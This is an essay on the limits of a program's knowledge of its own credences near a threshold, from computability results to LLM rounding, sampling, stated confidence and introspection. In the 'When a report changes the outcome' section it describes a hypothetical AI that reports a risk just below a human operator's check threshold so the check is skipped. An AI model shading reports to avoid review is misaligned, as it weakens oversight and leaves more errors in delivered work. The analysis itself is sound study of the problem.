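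But we can construct a sentence V that is true exactly when the agent either suspends judgment about V or has a credence in V below 1/2. If the agent suspends judgment, V is true, and an agent that knows this should be certain of V. But once it becomes certain, V is false. Bowen calls this kind of difficulty a revenge problem and argues that a rational agent can respond by having an indeterminate attitude, meaning that there is no definite fact about which attitude it has.

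The limit from computable analysis also applies to imprecise credences. If a program can only approximate the ends of a credence's range, it has no general way to decide whether the lower end is below 1/2.

### Norms that no program can follow

Lopez-Wild argues that a norm can't bind a real agent if no program could follow it, because "ought" implies "can". One of his examples is a lottery over all the whole numbers in which every number has probability 0. Suppose a program must calculate the probability of a set from a list of facts about its members. After it learns that the set contains every number up to m, the set might still be finite, with probability 0, or contain every number, with probability 1. Any estimate within 1/3 of one answer would be more than 1/3 away from the other. Lopez-Wild proves that this problem affects all credences that add up correctly only over finitely many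 alternatives. He concludes that rationality can't require anyone to have them.

By the same reasoning, an agent that can only approximate its credences has no obligation to be certain of every true threshold statement about them. This doesn't mean that it ought to remain uncertain. The obligation might still apply to an agent that stores its credences as exact fractions, because that agent can answer ordinary threshold questions.

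Lopez-Wild's argument may excuse agents from more than he intends. He says that bounded agents should have coherent credences, but no program can compute coherent credences over arithmetic. If "ought" implies "can", coherence is a norm only for agents that use simpler languages.

Jennifer Carr defends ideal norms and denies that "ought" implies "can" for them. As Lopez-Wild explains, Carr objects that theorists of bounded rationality excuse some limitations, such as a small memory, but not others, such as delusional reasoning, and that the choice is only a matter of convention. David Thorstad replies that the distinction is principled because it rests on an agent's cognitive architecture, the features of its mind that don't change over time. These include a fixed memory capacity but not the beliefs currently in memory. What is rational then depends on an agent's abilities and the time and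 effort needed to use them. Lopez-Wild prefers one standard for all agents, with the Turing machine as the common limit.

Carr's defence could support an ideal of perfect self-knowledge that programs can't reach, but it can't support an ideal that combines coherence with full introspection, because L rules out that combination for every agent. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, defends studying ideals that humans can't reach, but raises the problem of what an ideal agent should believe about its own perfection. Such an agent might reasonably be unsure that it is perfect, even if it is.

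### An agent that knows its credence to within a margin

The forecaster described earlier knows only that its credence in rain lies between 0.694 and 0.710. It is irrational by Uchii's standard, and it also falls short of the introspection that motivates Caie's argument. Roush would say it merely lacks information. Isaacs and Levinstein would have it act on its actual credence, about 0.6988, if its decision rule could use that number.

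Campbell-Moore's ranges and Bowen's imprecise credences describe agents that have no single credence to discover, so better approximations wouldn't help them. They would help the forecaster, which has an exact credence that it doesn't know.

On Carr's view, the forecaster falls short of an ideal. Lopez-Wild complains that ideal theories classify everyone as irrational without distinguishing small failures from large ones. *Epistemic Self-Doubt* mentions a possible answer from Christensen, that the closer a coherent agent comes to perfect knowledge of its credences, the more nearly it satisfies Self-Respect. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 in rain and is 99% confident that this is its exact credence. Coherence then requires its conditional credence in rain, given that its credence in rain is 0.7, to lie between about 0.697 and 0.707.

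An agent that is certain of its credence only to within 0.01 can still be far from satisfying Self-Respect for exact values. Suppose its credence in rain is 0.70, and it thinks that this credence is equally likely to be 0.70 or 0.71. Its credence in rain could coherently be 0.5 given the first possibility and 0.9 given the second, since these average to 0.7. Garrabrant and colleagues' introspection theorem avoids this problem because it doesn't concern exact values.

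Lopez-Wild's standard would still let us expect the forecaster to reduce its margin on request, because a program can do that. Under Thorstad's standard, what we can expect would also depend on how much computation that takes. If a user asks whether the credence is above 0.7 and the forecaster can find out by adding one more term to its sum, it would have little excuse for stopping early. A system that needed another month of computation might be rational to leave the question open.

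## Acting on a credence that is close to the threshold

A forecaster may rationally leave open whether its credence exceeds 0.7, but it may have to act before it finds out. Suppose a system should act if and only if its credence exceeds some number c. If a program that can only approximate its credence always reached a decision and followed this rule, its actions would show whether the credence exceeds c, which no such program can decide for every credence.

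The program could instead act only once it has confirmed that the credence is above c. With unlimited time, this follows the rule in a sense, but the program may never report that it will not act. A system that must either answer a question or say "I don't know" has to stop in both cases, and if its credence is exactly c, it will never stop if it waits to confirm that the credence is above or below c.

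### A rule for when to stop

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models state how confident a model should be before it answers. For a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. (On most current tests a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a model never loses by guessing.) With t = 0.8, the penalty is 4 points. If the model's credence in its answer is x, its expected score for answering is

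x − 4(1 − x) = 5(x − 0.8),

which is positive exactly when x is above 0.8.

A program with limited time can request approximations q₁, q₂ and so on, where qₙ is within 2⁻ⁿ of x, and apply these rules:

- Answer as soon as qₙ − 2⁻ⁿ is above 0.8.
- Abstain as soon as qₙ + 2⁻ⁿ is below 0.8.
- If neither has happened by n = 7, stop and do either.

If the program is still undecided at n = 7, both x and 0.8 are within 2⁻⁷ of q₇, so x is within 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) of 0.8. The expected score for answering is then between −0.078 and 0.078, so the worse choice lowers the expected score by at most about 0.08 points.

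| Credence in the answer | Expected score for answering | What the program does | Largest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | answers by n = 4 | 0 |
| 0.82 | 0.10 | answers by n = 7 | 0 |
| 0.805 | 0.025 | may still be undecided at n = 7 | 0.025 |
| 0.80 | 0 | is always undecided at n = 7 | 0 |
| 0.79 | −0.05 | may still be undecided at n = 7 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | −1.5 | abstains by n = 3 | 0 |

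A program that is still undecided can answer if q₇ is at least 0.8 and abstain otherwise. Then x can be on the wrong side of 0.8 by at most 2⁻⁷, which halves the bound to 0.04 points. This last step is an overlapping test, which always stops.

Errors lose more points when the threshold is close to 1. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected score for any threshold p as (x − p)/(1 − p). With p = 0.99, the penalty for a wrong answer is 99 points, and a program that stopped at n = 7 and answered could lose about 1.56 points. It would have to continue to n = 12 to keep the loss below 0.08.

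He and colleagues also trained a small open model to answer or abstain according to a threshold stated in the prompt. In an earlier attempt by other researchers, the model behaved almost identically whatever the threshold. Their training method compared several attempts at the same question and divided the differences in scores by the standard deviation. If half the attempts are right and half are wrong, this division turns the scores into +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, so the model can't learn from them how heavily mistakes are penalized. He and colleagues left out the division. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight tests, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

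But with a threshold of 0.9, an answer with an 81% chance of being right still loses 0.9 points on average, more than ten times the loss from stopping at n = 7 in the example. For a model like this one, misjudging its confidence matters much more than not knowing the last few binary places of a credence.

### When mistakes near the threshold are expensive

In the scoring example, answering and abstaining have the same expected score at the threshold of 0.8. Expected utility is an average weighted by credences, so it changes gradually as a credence changes, and an agent that chooses the wrong action near the threshold loses only a little. The best available expected score at credence x is the larger of 0 and 5(x − 0.8), which has no jump. A program can therefore calculate this score to any accuracy, even when it can't determine which action achieves it.

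An outside rule can make the loss jump at the threshold. Suppose a regulator deducts 100 points whenever the system answers with a credence below 0.8, however slightly. A program that has not determined which side of 0.8 its credence is on should then abstain, which still loses at most 0.08 points. But if the regulator also deducts 100 points for abstaining with a credence of 0.8 or more, neither choice is safe. By the continuity proof, any program that always stops makes the wrong choice for some credence close to 0.8, and so loses at least 100 points there, however accurate its approximations are.

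Better approximations only make these cases rarer. If the system's credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one in 32 is within 2⁻⁶ of 0.8, and about one in 262,144 is within 2⁻¹⁹. But credences can cluster at a threshold, as a logical inductor's do for the liar sentence "my credence in this sentence today is below 0.8".

Small errors can also cause large losses when the payoff depends on the credence itself. Alice gets her promotion only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2, so she loses the promotion if her credence rises from 0.499 to 0.501. A published forecast can have a similar effect if it changes what people do.

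### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is a margin with a default action. For example, the system answers only if it has confirmed by n = 7 that its credence is above 0.8, and otherwise abstains. It then never answers with a credence of 0.8 or less, so the method suits a rule that penalizes only that mistake. But it sometimes abstains when answering would be worth as much as 0.078 points. As with any overlapping test, two systems with the same credence may behave differently.

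A default can also help a self-modelling agent predict its own actions. To forecast traffic, the flood-warning system has to predict whether it will issue a warning. If the warning depends on the result of an overlapping test, and the flood risk doesn't depend on the warning, the system can run the test first and base its traffic forecast on the result, without determining which side of 0.7 its credence is on.

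Randomising makes the chance of each action depend only on the credence. Suppose the system answers with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at a credence of 0.79 to 1 at 0.81. At 0.805 it answers three times out of four, and its expected loss is 0.00625 points, the maximum at any credence. The system draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers if the number is below the required probability. This comparison finishes with probability 1, but no fixed time limit is guaranteed to be enough. The system also treats some identical cases differently purely by chance, which may be hard to defend to the people affected.

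For an action that continues over time, the system can use separate thresholds for starting and stopping. For example, a flood-warning system whose approximations are within 0.01 of its credence could start a warning when the approximation reaches 0.71 and end it when the approximation falls below 0.69. It then starts warnings only at credences of at least 0.70 and ends them only at credences below 0.70, and tiny fluctuations don't keep switching the warning on and off. But what it does at 0.70 depends on the past, so two towns facing the same risk may be treated differently because one river has been rising and the other falling.

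The system could instead refer undecided cases to a person. With ordinary payoffs this is often not worthwhile. In the scoring example, the system can limit its loss to 0.04 points by following q₇, and the person's time may be worth more than that. Referral makes more sense when a rule attaches large penalties to both mistakes. A person who knows the answer can settle the original question, but one who doesn't may be no better than the system at telling whether its credence is above 0.8. Whether the system refers a case also depends on the approximations, so there is no sharp line between the cases it refers and those it handles itself.

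### Lamport's argument about physical devices

Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can always make a discrete choice from a continuous input within a fixed time. The name comes from an old problem about a donkey that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, the donkey starts at position x, and A(x) is its position a week later. If the donkey starts at a bale, it stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. Lamport assumes that the laws of physics make A continuous. A then takes every value between 0 and 1, so for some range of starting positions the donkey is still between the bales after a week. The same argument works for any other length of time.

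Indecision can be dangerous when time is short. Lamport describes a driver who stops at an unguarded railway crossing and then either crosses or waits for the train. A driver who arrives early enough is across the track when the train comes, and one who arrives after the train has reached the crossing is still on the near side. By continuity, for some arrival times in between, the car is on the track when the train comes. Telling drivers to wait if they can't decide doesn't help, because they must then decide whether they can decide. Random disturbances don't help either. They make it almost impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge deliberately, but they can also push a falling ball back towards the edge.

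Computer engineers met this problem when they designed circuits that check for signals from other devices. If a circuit reads a signal while it is changing from 0 to 5 volts, it may produce 2.5 volts, which some parts of the computer treat as a 0 and others as a 1. Engineers can't eliminate the problem within a fixed time, but in a well-designed circuit the chance that the output is still between 0 and 1 falls exponentially with the waiting time. Waiting for the time it takes to run a few more instructions can make this failure much rarer than other kinds. The computer could also wait as long as necessary, which usually isn't long, but most computers run on a fixed clock.

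The program in the scoring example can always stop by n = 7 despite Lamport's argument because it compares exact fractions, which a computer stores as clearly separate voltages, and because its choice can depend on which approximations it receives. If a credence comes from data already in digital form, the physical problem has usually been dealt with before the program starts. The problem returns when a system must turn a continuous measurement, such as the water level in a river, into digits by a deadline.

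The main premise to question is that the device responds continuously. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* objects that this must be proved before we can use this kind of argument, since some reasonable mathematical models that combine discrete and continuous variables allow a reliable decision device. Lamport accepts that no experiment could establish continuity or show that a device needs unlimited time. He takes the principle as a warning that decisions may occasionally take much longer than expected. In one kind of test, engineers can make a circuit take milliseconds to decide when it normally decides within a microsecond.

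### Decision theory with only continuous acts

Lamport notes that we can sometimes avoid the problem by making the choice less discrete, for example by ordering half chocolate and half vanilla ice cream. The traders in a logical inductor do something similar when they buy 0.4 of a share near a threshold. But the standard foundations of expected utility theory rely on acts that jump at a threshold, so we need to know whether the theory still works without them.

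In 1954 Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's credences and utilities from its preferences among acts. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Savage's proof often combines two acts into one, for example by taking the outcome of one treatment if a patient's cholesterol is below 20 and that of another otherwise. He assumes that the agent can rank all such combinations, including those whose outcome changes abruptly at the boundary.

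Pivato and Vergopoulos (2018), in *Subjective expected utility with imperfect perception*, point out that a drug's effect cannot change abruptly at a boundary if the effect varies continuously with the patient's blood chemistry. The doctor may also be unable to tell which side of the boundary the patient is on. In their example, the boundary is a total cholesterol of 20 milligrams per decilitre. Measurements put one kind of cholesterol between 7.45 and 8.55 and another between 10.2 and 11.8, so the total is between 17.65 and 20.35 and could be on either side of the boundary.

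Their agent ranks only continuous acts, and its observations overlap at their boundaries, as the two answers of an overlapping test do. Instead of splicing, they require a weaker condition. For any two acts, the agent must have a feasible act that matches the first exactly on one side of a boundary and is as good as the second on the other side. For example, a payoff of 1 on one side could fall gradually to slightly below 0 on the other, so that its average value there is 0.

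Under this requirement, Pivato and Vergopoulos prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy their axioms maximises expected utility. Its preferences determine exactly one credence for every observable event, and a continuous utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. So an agent can have precise credences even if it cannot perform any act that jumps at a threshold.

However, choosing between two continuous acts is still a discrete decision. A doctor who must prescribe one of two drugs faces a threshold at any credence where the drugs have equal expected benefits. The theory assumes that the agent can rank any two feasible acts, even when they are tied, and can tell whether it strictly prefers one outcome to another. A program that only approximates expected utilities can't always do either.

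### Trusting a successor

An agent may also have to decide whether to let its later self choose freely or to change that later self first. Demski and colleagues say an agent trusts its successor if it doesn't prefer to modify that successor. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything.

Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses one plan covering every possible observation. If modifying itself has the same effect as planning the resulting behaviour from the start, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and so has no later decision to trust.

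An agent that chooses separately for each observation can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses either a red or a green button on two occasions, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green both times, 5 dollars for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red now. A second theorem assumes that such failures don't happen and shows that the agent then trusts itself, but Demski and colleagues consider this assumption unjustified.

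In their third theorem, the agent reasons about how its later self decides. It is certain that its later self will take whichever action has the highest expected utility, but it doesn't know which action that is. The theorem also has to limit each self-modification to one later choice and assume that the agent's choices coordinate well. Its strongest assumption is that the agent expects at least as much utility from "the best action, whatever it turns out to be" as from any specific action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

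The theorem requires too much of an agent that works with approximations. Suppose the successor can choose between actions with expected utilities of 0.50 and 0.51, but calculates each only to within 0.01, so it may choose the worse one. If the earlier agent thinks this has a 20% chance, it should expect a utility of 0.508, slightly less than the theorem requires. The agent can approximate the higher of the two values as closely as it likes, but that doesn't guarantee its successor will achieve that value. The theorem also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest handling these with the reflective credences of Christiano and colleagues, but acknowledge that no feasible computation can produce such credences.

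*Tiling Without Omniscience* allows for an error instead of requiring exact knowledge. If the agent's expectation falls short of the required value by at most ε, its preference for modifying itself is also at most ε, so the proof doesn't amplify the error. Mistakes about which action is best add further errors of the same kind. Under additional conditions, which can include trying every relevant combination of actions infinitely often, a learning agent's average error tends to zero. If there is a gap between the best combination and the next best, the agent chooses the best one in almost all rounds. Without that gap, the proof guarantees only that the average loss tends to zero.

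The agent acts directly on its current estimates without needing to know what they are, so the proof avoids an endless series of credences about credences. But an average error that tends to zero still allows occasional large errors, and a single irreversible self-modification could do lasting harm. Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* describes a follow-up paper that treats self-modification more realistically, by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

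Reflective oracles would make exact self-prediction possible, but *Seeking Collaborators* argues that theorems based on them wouldn't explain how to trust an agent whose actions we can't foresee in detail. Demski and colleagues prefer to start from logical inductors, which raise two other difficulties. An updateless agent relies on its earliest credences, but a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. The agent also needs credences about its own complete state of belief, but a sentence listing all of an inductor's current prices is much longer than any sentence it has priced. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for assigning credences to such long sentences.

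In *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile for the research training programme MATS, Demski describes a newer project on when one logical inductor should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents AI progress. The self-trust theorem doesn't settle this, because it covers only an inductor's trust in its own later credences.

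## What language models can report about their own uncertainty

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The computer stores each probability with a fixed number of binary digits, so each stored value is an exact fraction. The software that runs the model can therefore always get an answer when it compares one of these values with 0.7.

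In BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI systems, the numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. A probability in this format can't be exactly 0.7, and the two closest values are 179/256 (about 0.699) and 180/256 (about 0.703). Two tokens can have exactly the same score, but the software can detect the tie and break it by a fixed rule. The halting problem doesn't apply, because the calculation for each token has a fixed length.

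Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability that such a model ends with a particular answer is a sum over every possible chain. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and chains of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰⁵ chains. If chain length is limited, the sum is still an exact fraction, so comparing it with 0.7 is decidable in principle, but nobody could carry out the calculation.

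The undecidability result therefore doesn't apply to these probabilities, but rounding errors, the amount of sampling required, or the effects of the answer itself can still make a threshold question hard to answer.

### How rounding changes an answer

The stored probabilities only approximate those that exact arithmetic would give. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

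Most of these errors are tiny, but they can change the text when a model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If two tokens are almost tied, a small error can reverse their order. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text may differ too.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test that gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. Although the model used greedy decoding, it produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

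The differences came from other requests on the same server. A server processes several requests together to save time, and the size of the group affects how the software splits up long additions. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote these calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the group's size, and all 1,000 texts were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new method instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

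A fixed order makes the result repeatable, but not necessarily closer to the exact value. The result may still differ on another processor.

Rounding errors can shift a model's probabilities by a few percentage points. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models in 12 configurations that differed in the type and number of processors and the number of requests handled at once. In one example, two runs produced identical text up to a certain point. The first run then gave the next token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. If we asked whether the model's probability for "know" was above 48%, the answer would be yes for the first run and no for the second, even though the software could make both comparisons exactly.

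A changed token early in a long chain of reasoning can also change the final answer. For one small reasoning model using BF16, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations. With FP32, a 32-bit format, accuracy didn't vary.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how close the top two tokens' scores are when a change of number format changes the text. They compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, which keeps three more binary digits. Across six models, between 49% and 100% of prompts led to different texts in the two formats. TinyLlama, a small model, produced different texts for 59 of 100 mathematics problems. Where the texts first differed, the top two scores were exactly equal in 30 of the 59 cases, and the median difference was about 0.00001.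 At comparable points in texts that agreed, the median difference was about 5.9.

Rounding the scores to multiples of 0.001 before comparing them did not help, because the two formats typically gave scores that differed by more than that. Rounding to larger multiples would still leave boundaries that a small error could push a score across. Recalculating the final scores in FP32 whenever the top two were within 0.001 of each other worked better. This affected only about 1% of the tokens and added less than 4% to the running time, but it raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor. The method is like a program that obtains a better approximation only when a credence is close to the threshold. But the benefit disappeared when the server handled eight or more requests at once, because errors from earlier in the calculation then mattered more.

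Greedy decoding always stops and doesn't always pick the same token. By the continuity theorem, when such a procedure works from approximate scores, its choice must depend on the approximation used for some possible scores. The theorem doesn't establish how often real prompts produce such scores. A model accepts only finitely many prompts of a given length, so in principle none of them might produce a near-tie. The experiments show that near-ties are common, at least in long texts from small and medium-sized models.

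### Estimating a probability from repeated answers

When a model reasons before answering, we can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer appears. The model must pick its tokens at random according to their probabilities.

Suppose the true probability is 0.71 and we want to know whether it is above 0.7. We reach the wrong conclusion if the observed fraction is 0.7 or less. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of such errors. With N independent samples, the chance that the observed fraction is too low by d or more is at most

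e^(−2Nd²),

and the same bound applies to the chance that it is too high by d or more. To keep the chance of a wrong conclusion to 5%, it is enough to take N = ln 20 / (2d²) samples, where d is the distance between the probability and the threshold.

| Distance from the threshold | Samples needed for at most 5% error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 150 |
| 0.05 | about 600 |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 |
| 0.001 | about 1.5 million |

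The bound covers every probability, so it somewhat overstates the number of samples needed for any particular one. Near 0.7, a normal approximation gives about 5,700 samples for a distance of 0.01 from the threshold. By either estimate, a probability ten times closer to the threshold takes a hundred times as many samples. A program that calculates approximations directly needs only three or four more binary places to make its error ten times smaller.

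Researchers usually take far fewer samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines 4 attempts at each question by default and 32 for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. With 32 samples, Hoeffding's bound guarantees at most a 5% chance of error only if the probability is at least 0.22 from the threshold.

We usually don't know the distance in advance, so we might keep sampling until the result is clear. This method has trouble in the same case as the side-by-side search for "above" and "below". Suppose a sampling procedure has at most a 5% chance of a wrong answer for every probability other than 0.7. For probabilities slightly below 0.7, it answers "above" at most 5% of the time. The chance that it has answered "above" after any fixed number of samples is a polynomial in the probability, and therefore continuous,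 so the 5% limit also holds at exactly 0.7. The same is true of the answer "below". So if the probability is exactly 0.7, the procedure runs forever at least 90% of the time.

More samples give a better estimate of how often a model gives an answer, but they don't show whether the answer is right. In describing a new method for detecting overconfidence, the MIT Jameel Clinic points out that repeating a question measures a model's self-confidence, and that a model can be confidently wrong. If a model gives the same false date every time, 15,000 samples will produce an estimated probability very close to 1 for that date.

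### When a report changes the outcome

Self-reference causes problems even for a system that can calculate every probability exactly. Suppose an AI system reports the risk that a piece of its work contains an error. The risk is 0.3 if a human operator doesn't check the work and 0.05 if the operator does. The operator checks whenever the reported risk is 0.2 or more.

| Reported risk | Does the operator check? | Actual risk |
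|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no | 0.3 |
| 0.19 | no | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | yes | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | yes | 0.05 |

No report is accurate because, as with the threshold liar, the jump leaves no fixed point. Any report below 0.2 is too low by more than 0.1, and any report of 0.2 or more is too high by at least 0.15.

The situation also creates a bad incentive if developers reward the system only for keeping its reported risk close to the actual risk. The system's best report is then just below 0.2, which is wrong by only slightly more than 0.1. But that report leads the operator to skip the check, so the work has a 30% chance of containing an error instead of 5%.

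A more gradual response makes an accurate report possible. Suppose the operator's chance of checking rises in a straight line from 0 at a reported risk of 0.1 to 1 at a reported risk of 0.3. For a report r in this range, the actual risk is

0.3 − 0.25 × (r − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.425 − 1.25r.

This equals r when r is 0.425/2.25, or about 0.189. The operator then checks about 44% of the time.

The system may not find this number by trial and error. Suppose it starts with a report of 0.2 and then always reports the error rate that followed its previous report. Its next reports are 0.175, 0.206 and 0.167. They move away from 0.189 because any change in the report changes the error rate by 1.25 times as much in the opposite direction. Eventually the reports alternate between 0.05 and 0.3. If the system instead moves only halfway towards the observed error rate each time, its next reports are 0.1875, 0.1891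 and 0.1889, which converge to the right value.

The system could also avoid the problem by reporting two numbers, a risk of 0.3 without a check and 0.05 with one. Neither number depends on what the operator decides, so both are accurate even if the operator keeps the sharp cut-off at 0.2.

Tests of models' confidence usually exclude this kind of feedback, because researchers grade each answer in the same way whatever confidence the model reports.

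### Separating these limits from miscalibration

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Many models are badly calibrated for reasons unrelated to thresholds or self-reference. Their training may not have taught them how often they are wrong.

| Failure | When it occurs | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding reverses a comparison | when the numbers are very close | more precision near the threshold |
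| Sampling gives the wrong side | when the probability is close to the threshold | more samples |
| A report makes itself inaccurate | when someone acts on the report | a gradual response, or a separate risk for each action |
| Miscalibration | at any level of confidence | training, or adjusting the confidence to match past results |

The size of an error often shows which kind it is. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in a group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. A user who accepts only answers with reported confidence above 80% will accept all of these, although their accuracy is 20 points below that threshold. More binary digits or more samples would not correct the error.

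Training can also make calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers.

### Token probability, repeated answers and stated confidence

Software can read the probability a model assigns to an answer's tokens, and researchers can measure how often the model repeats an answer. A user who only has a chat window usually sees neither, and has to ask the model how confident it is. The model writes its confidence as more text, and its calculation does not guarantee that the number it writes will equal either the token probability or the repetition rate.

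Comparisons of these measures have reached different conclusions. A 2023 study found that stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities of sampled answers. Two 2024 studies found that token probability was better for less common questions, and that agreement among samples was better than stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure token probability.

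Kim and Kang tested five open models on four sets of questions. Each model wrote an answer and the probability that the answer was correct. Kim and Kang then kept the answer and the stated confidence fixed, and measured the probability the model gave the answer's tokens after different prompts, using the geometric mean for answers of several tokens. The average was 0.149 after a prompt containing only the question and the word "Answer:", and 0.732 for the same answers after the original prompt, which asked for a guess and its probability.

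The model assigns different probabilities to the same words after different prompts, so whether its probability for an answer is above 0.7 can depend on the prompt. Rounding doesn't explain a difference this large, and we have to specify which probability we mean.

The choice of prompt also affects which measure looks better. Kim and Kang calculated how often each measure was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. Stated confidence scored 0.702 on average. Token probability scored 0.568 after the plain question and 0.757 after the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the better measure changed with the prompt by more than chance could easily explain. The same kind of shift appeared in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters.

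When Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked models for their confidence in it, the models stated nearly the same confidence for correct answers as for plausible wrong ones.

 

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of how models interpret words for probability, cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found stated confidence less reliable than token probability and more prone to overconfidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, that report almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. If we asked such a model whether its confidence was above 0.7, it would nearly always say yes, and we would learn very little from the answer.

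The two measures can also be only weakly related. In an experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), token probability explained only 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence within the same run. Stated confidence was more closely related to the model's ratings of the same answers in another run, with a correlation of 0.63.

A language model writes its confidence as tokens, so the number can jump when two digits are almost equally likely. Suppose a model has written "0." and gives 9 a 51% chance of coming next and 8 a 49% chance. With greedy decoding it writes 0.9, but a small rounding error could make it write 0.8. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes using the probabilities of all the digits instead of only the one the model writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* does this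 by counting the digit 9 as 0.95, 8 as 0.85 and so on, and taking the average weighted by probability. In the example, the average is 0.901, and a small change in the digits' probabilities changes it only slightly.

This average removes the jump, but it can still be badly calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* also tests a training method called CalibSFT. One of its measures takes several attempts at a question and averages the confidence stated in those that reached the most common answer. Training reduced this measure's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from about 18 to 10 percentage points on questions similar to the training questions and from about 31 to 18 points on other kinds of questions. Training could not have reduced these errors if they came only from a limit on what programs can compute.

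### Internal signals and introspection

A model might use information about its own uncertainty without being able to report it accurately. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions, each with four possible answers, and recorded the probability of the answer it chose. They adjusted these probabilities to match the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions. Then they asked the original questions again, with a fifth option to abstain.

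GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and an extra 10 points of confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. This gradual change resembles a continuous threshold indicator, but it doesn't show that the model chooses at random near the threshold. GPT-4o used greedy decoding, so the gradual curve could also come from unmeasured differences between questions.

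To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it was very confident and questions where it was less confident, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on only 7% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, so the push made it answer more often without adding to its knowledge.

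Stated confidence also helped predict when the models would abstain, even after the researchers took token probability into account. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures capture only part of a richer internal signal. If so, a language model may have no single number to call its credence. The proofs about threshold questions start with one definite number, so for a language model we first have to choose which number to ask about.

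For a model to introspect, its report has to depend on its internal state in the right way. A plausible report isn't enough, because the model could have learned from its training text what such reports look like. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests this by adding the internal pattern for a known concept to a model's activity and checking whether the model reports it. Models sometimes detected the added concept and named it correctly. According to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so on about 20% of trials without training for the task, and less capable models did much worse.

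This is evidence that models have some access to their internal states, but that access is unreliable. It also doesn't show how precisely a model can report a probability. A model might detect a concept that researchers have added and still be unable to report whether one of its token probabilities is 0.6 or 0.8.

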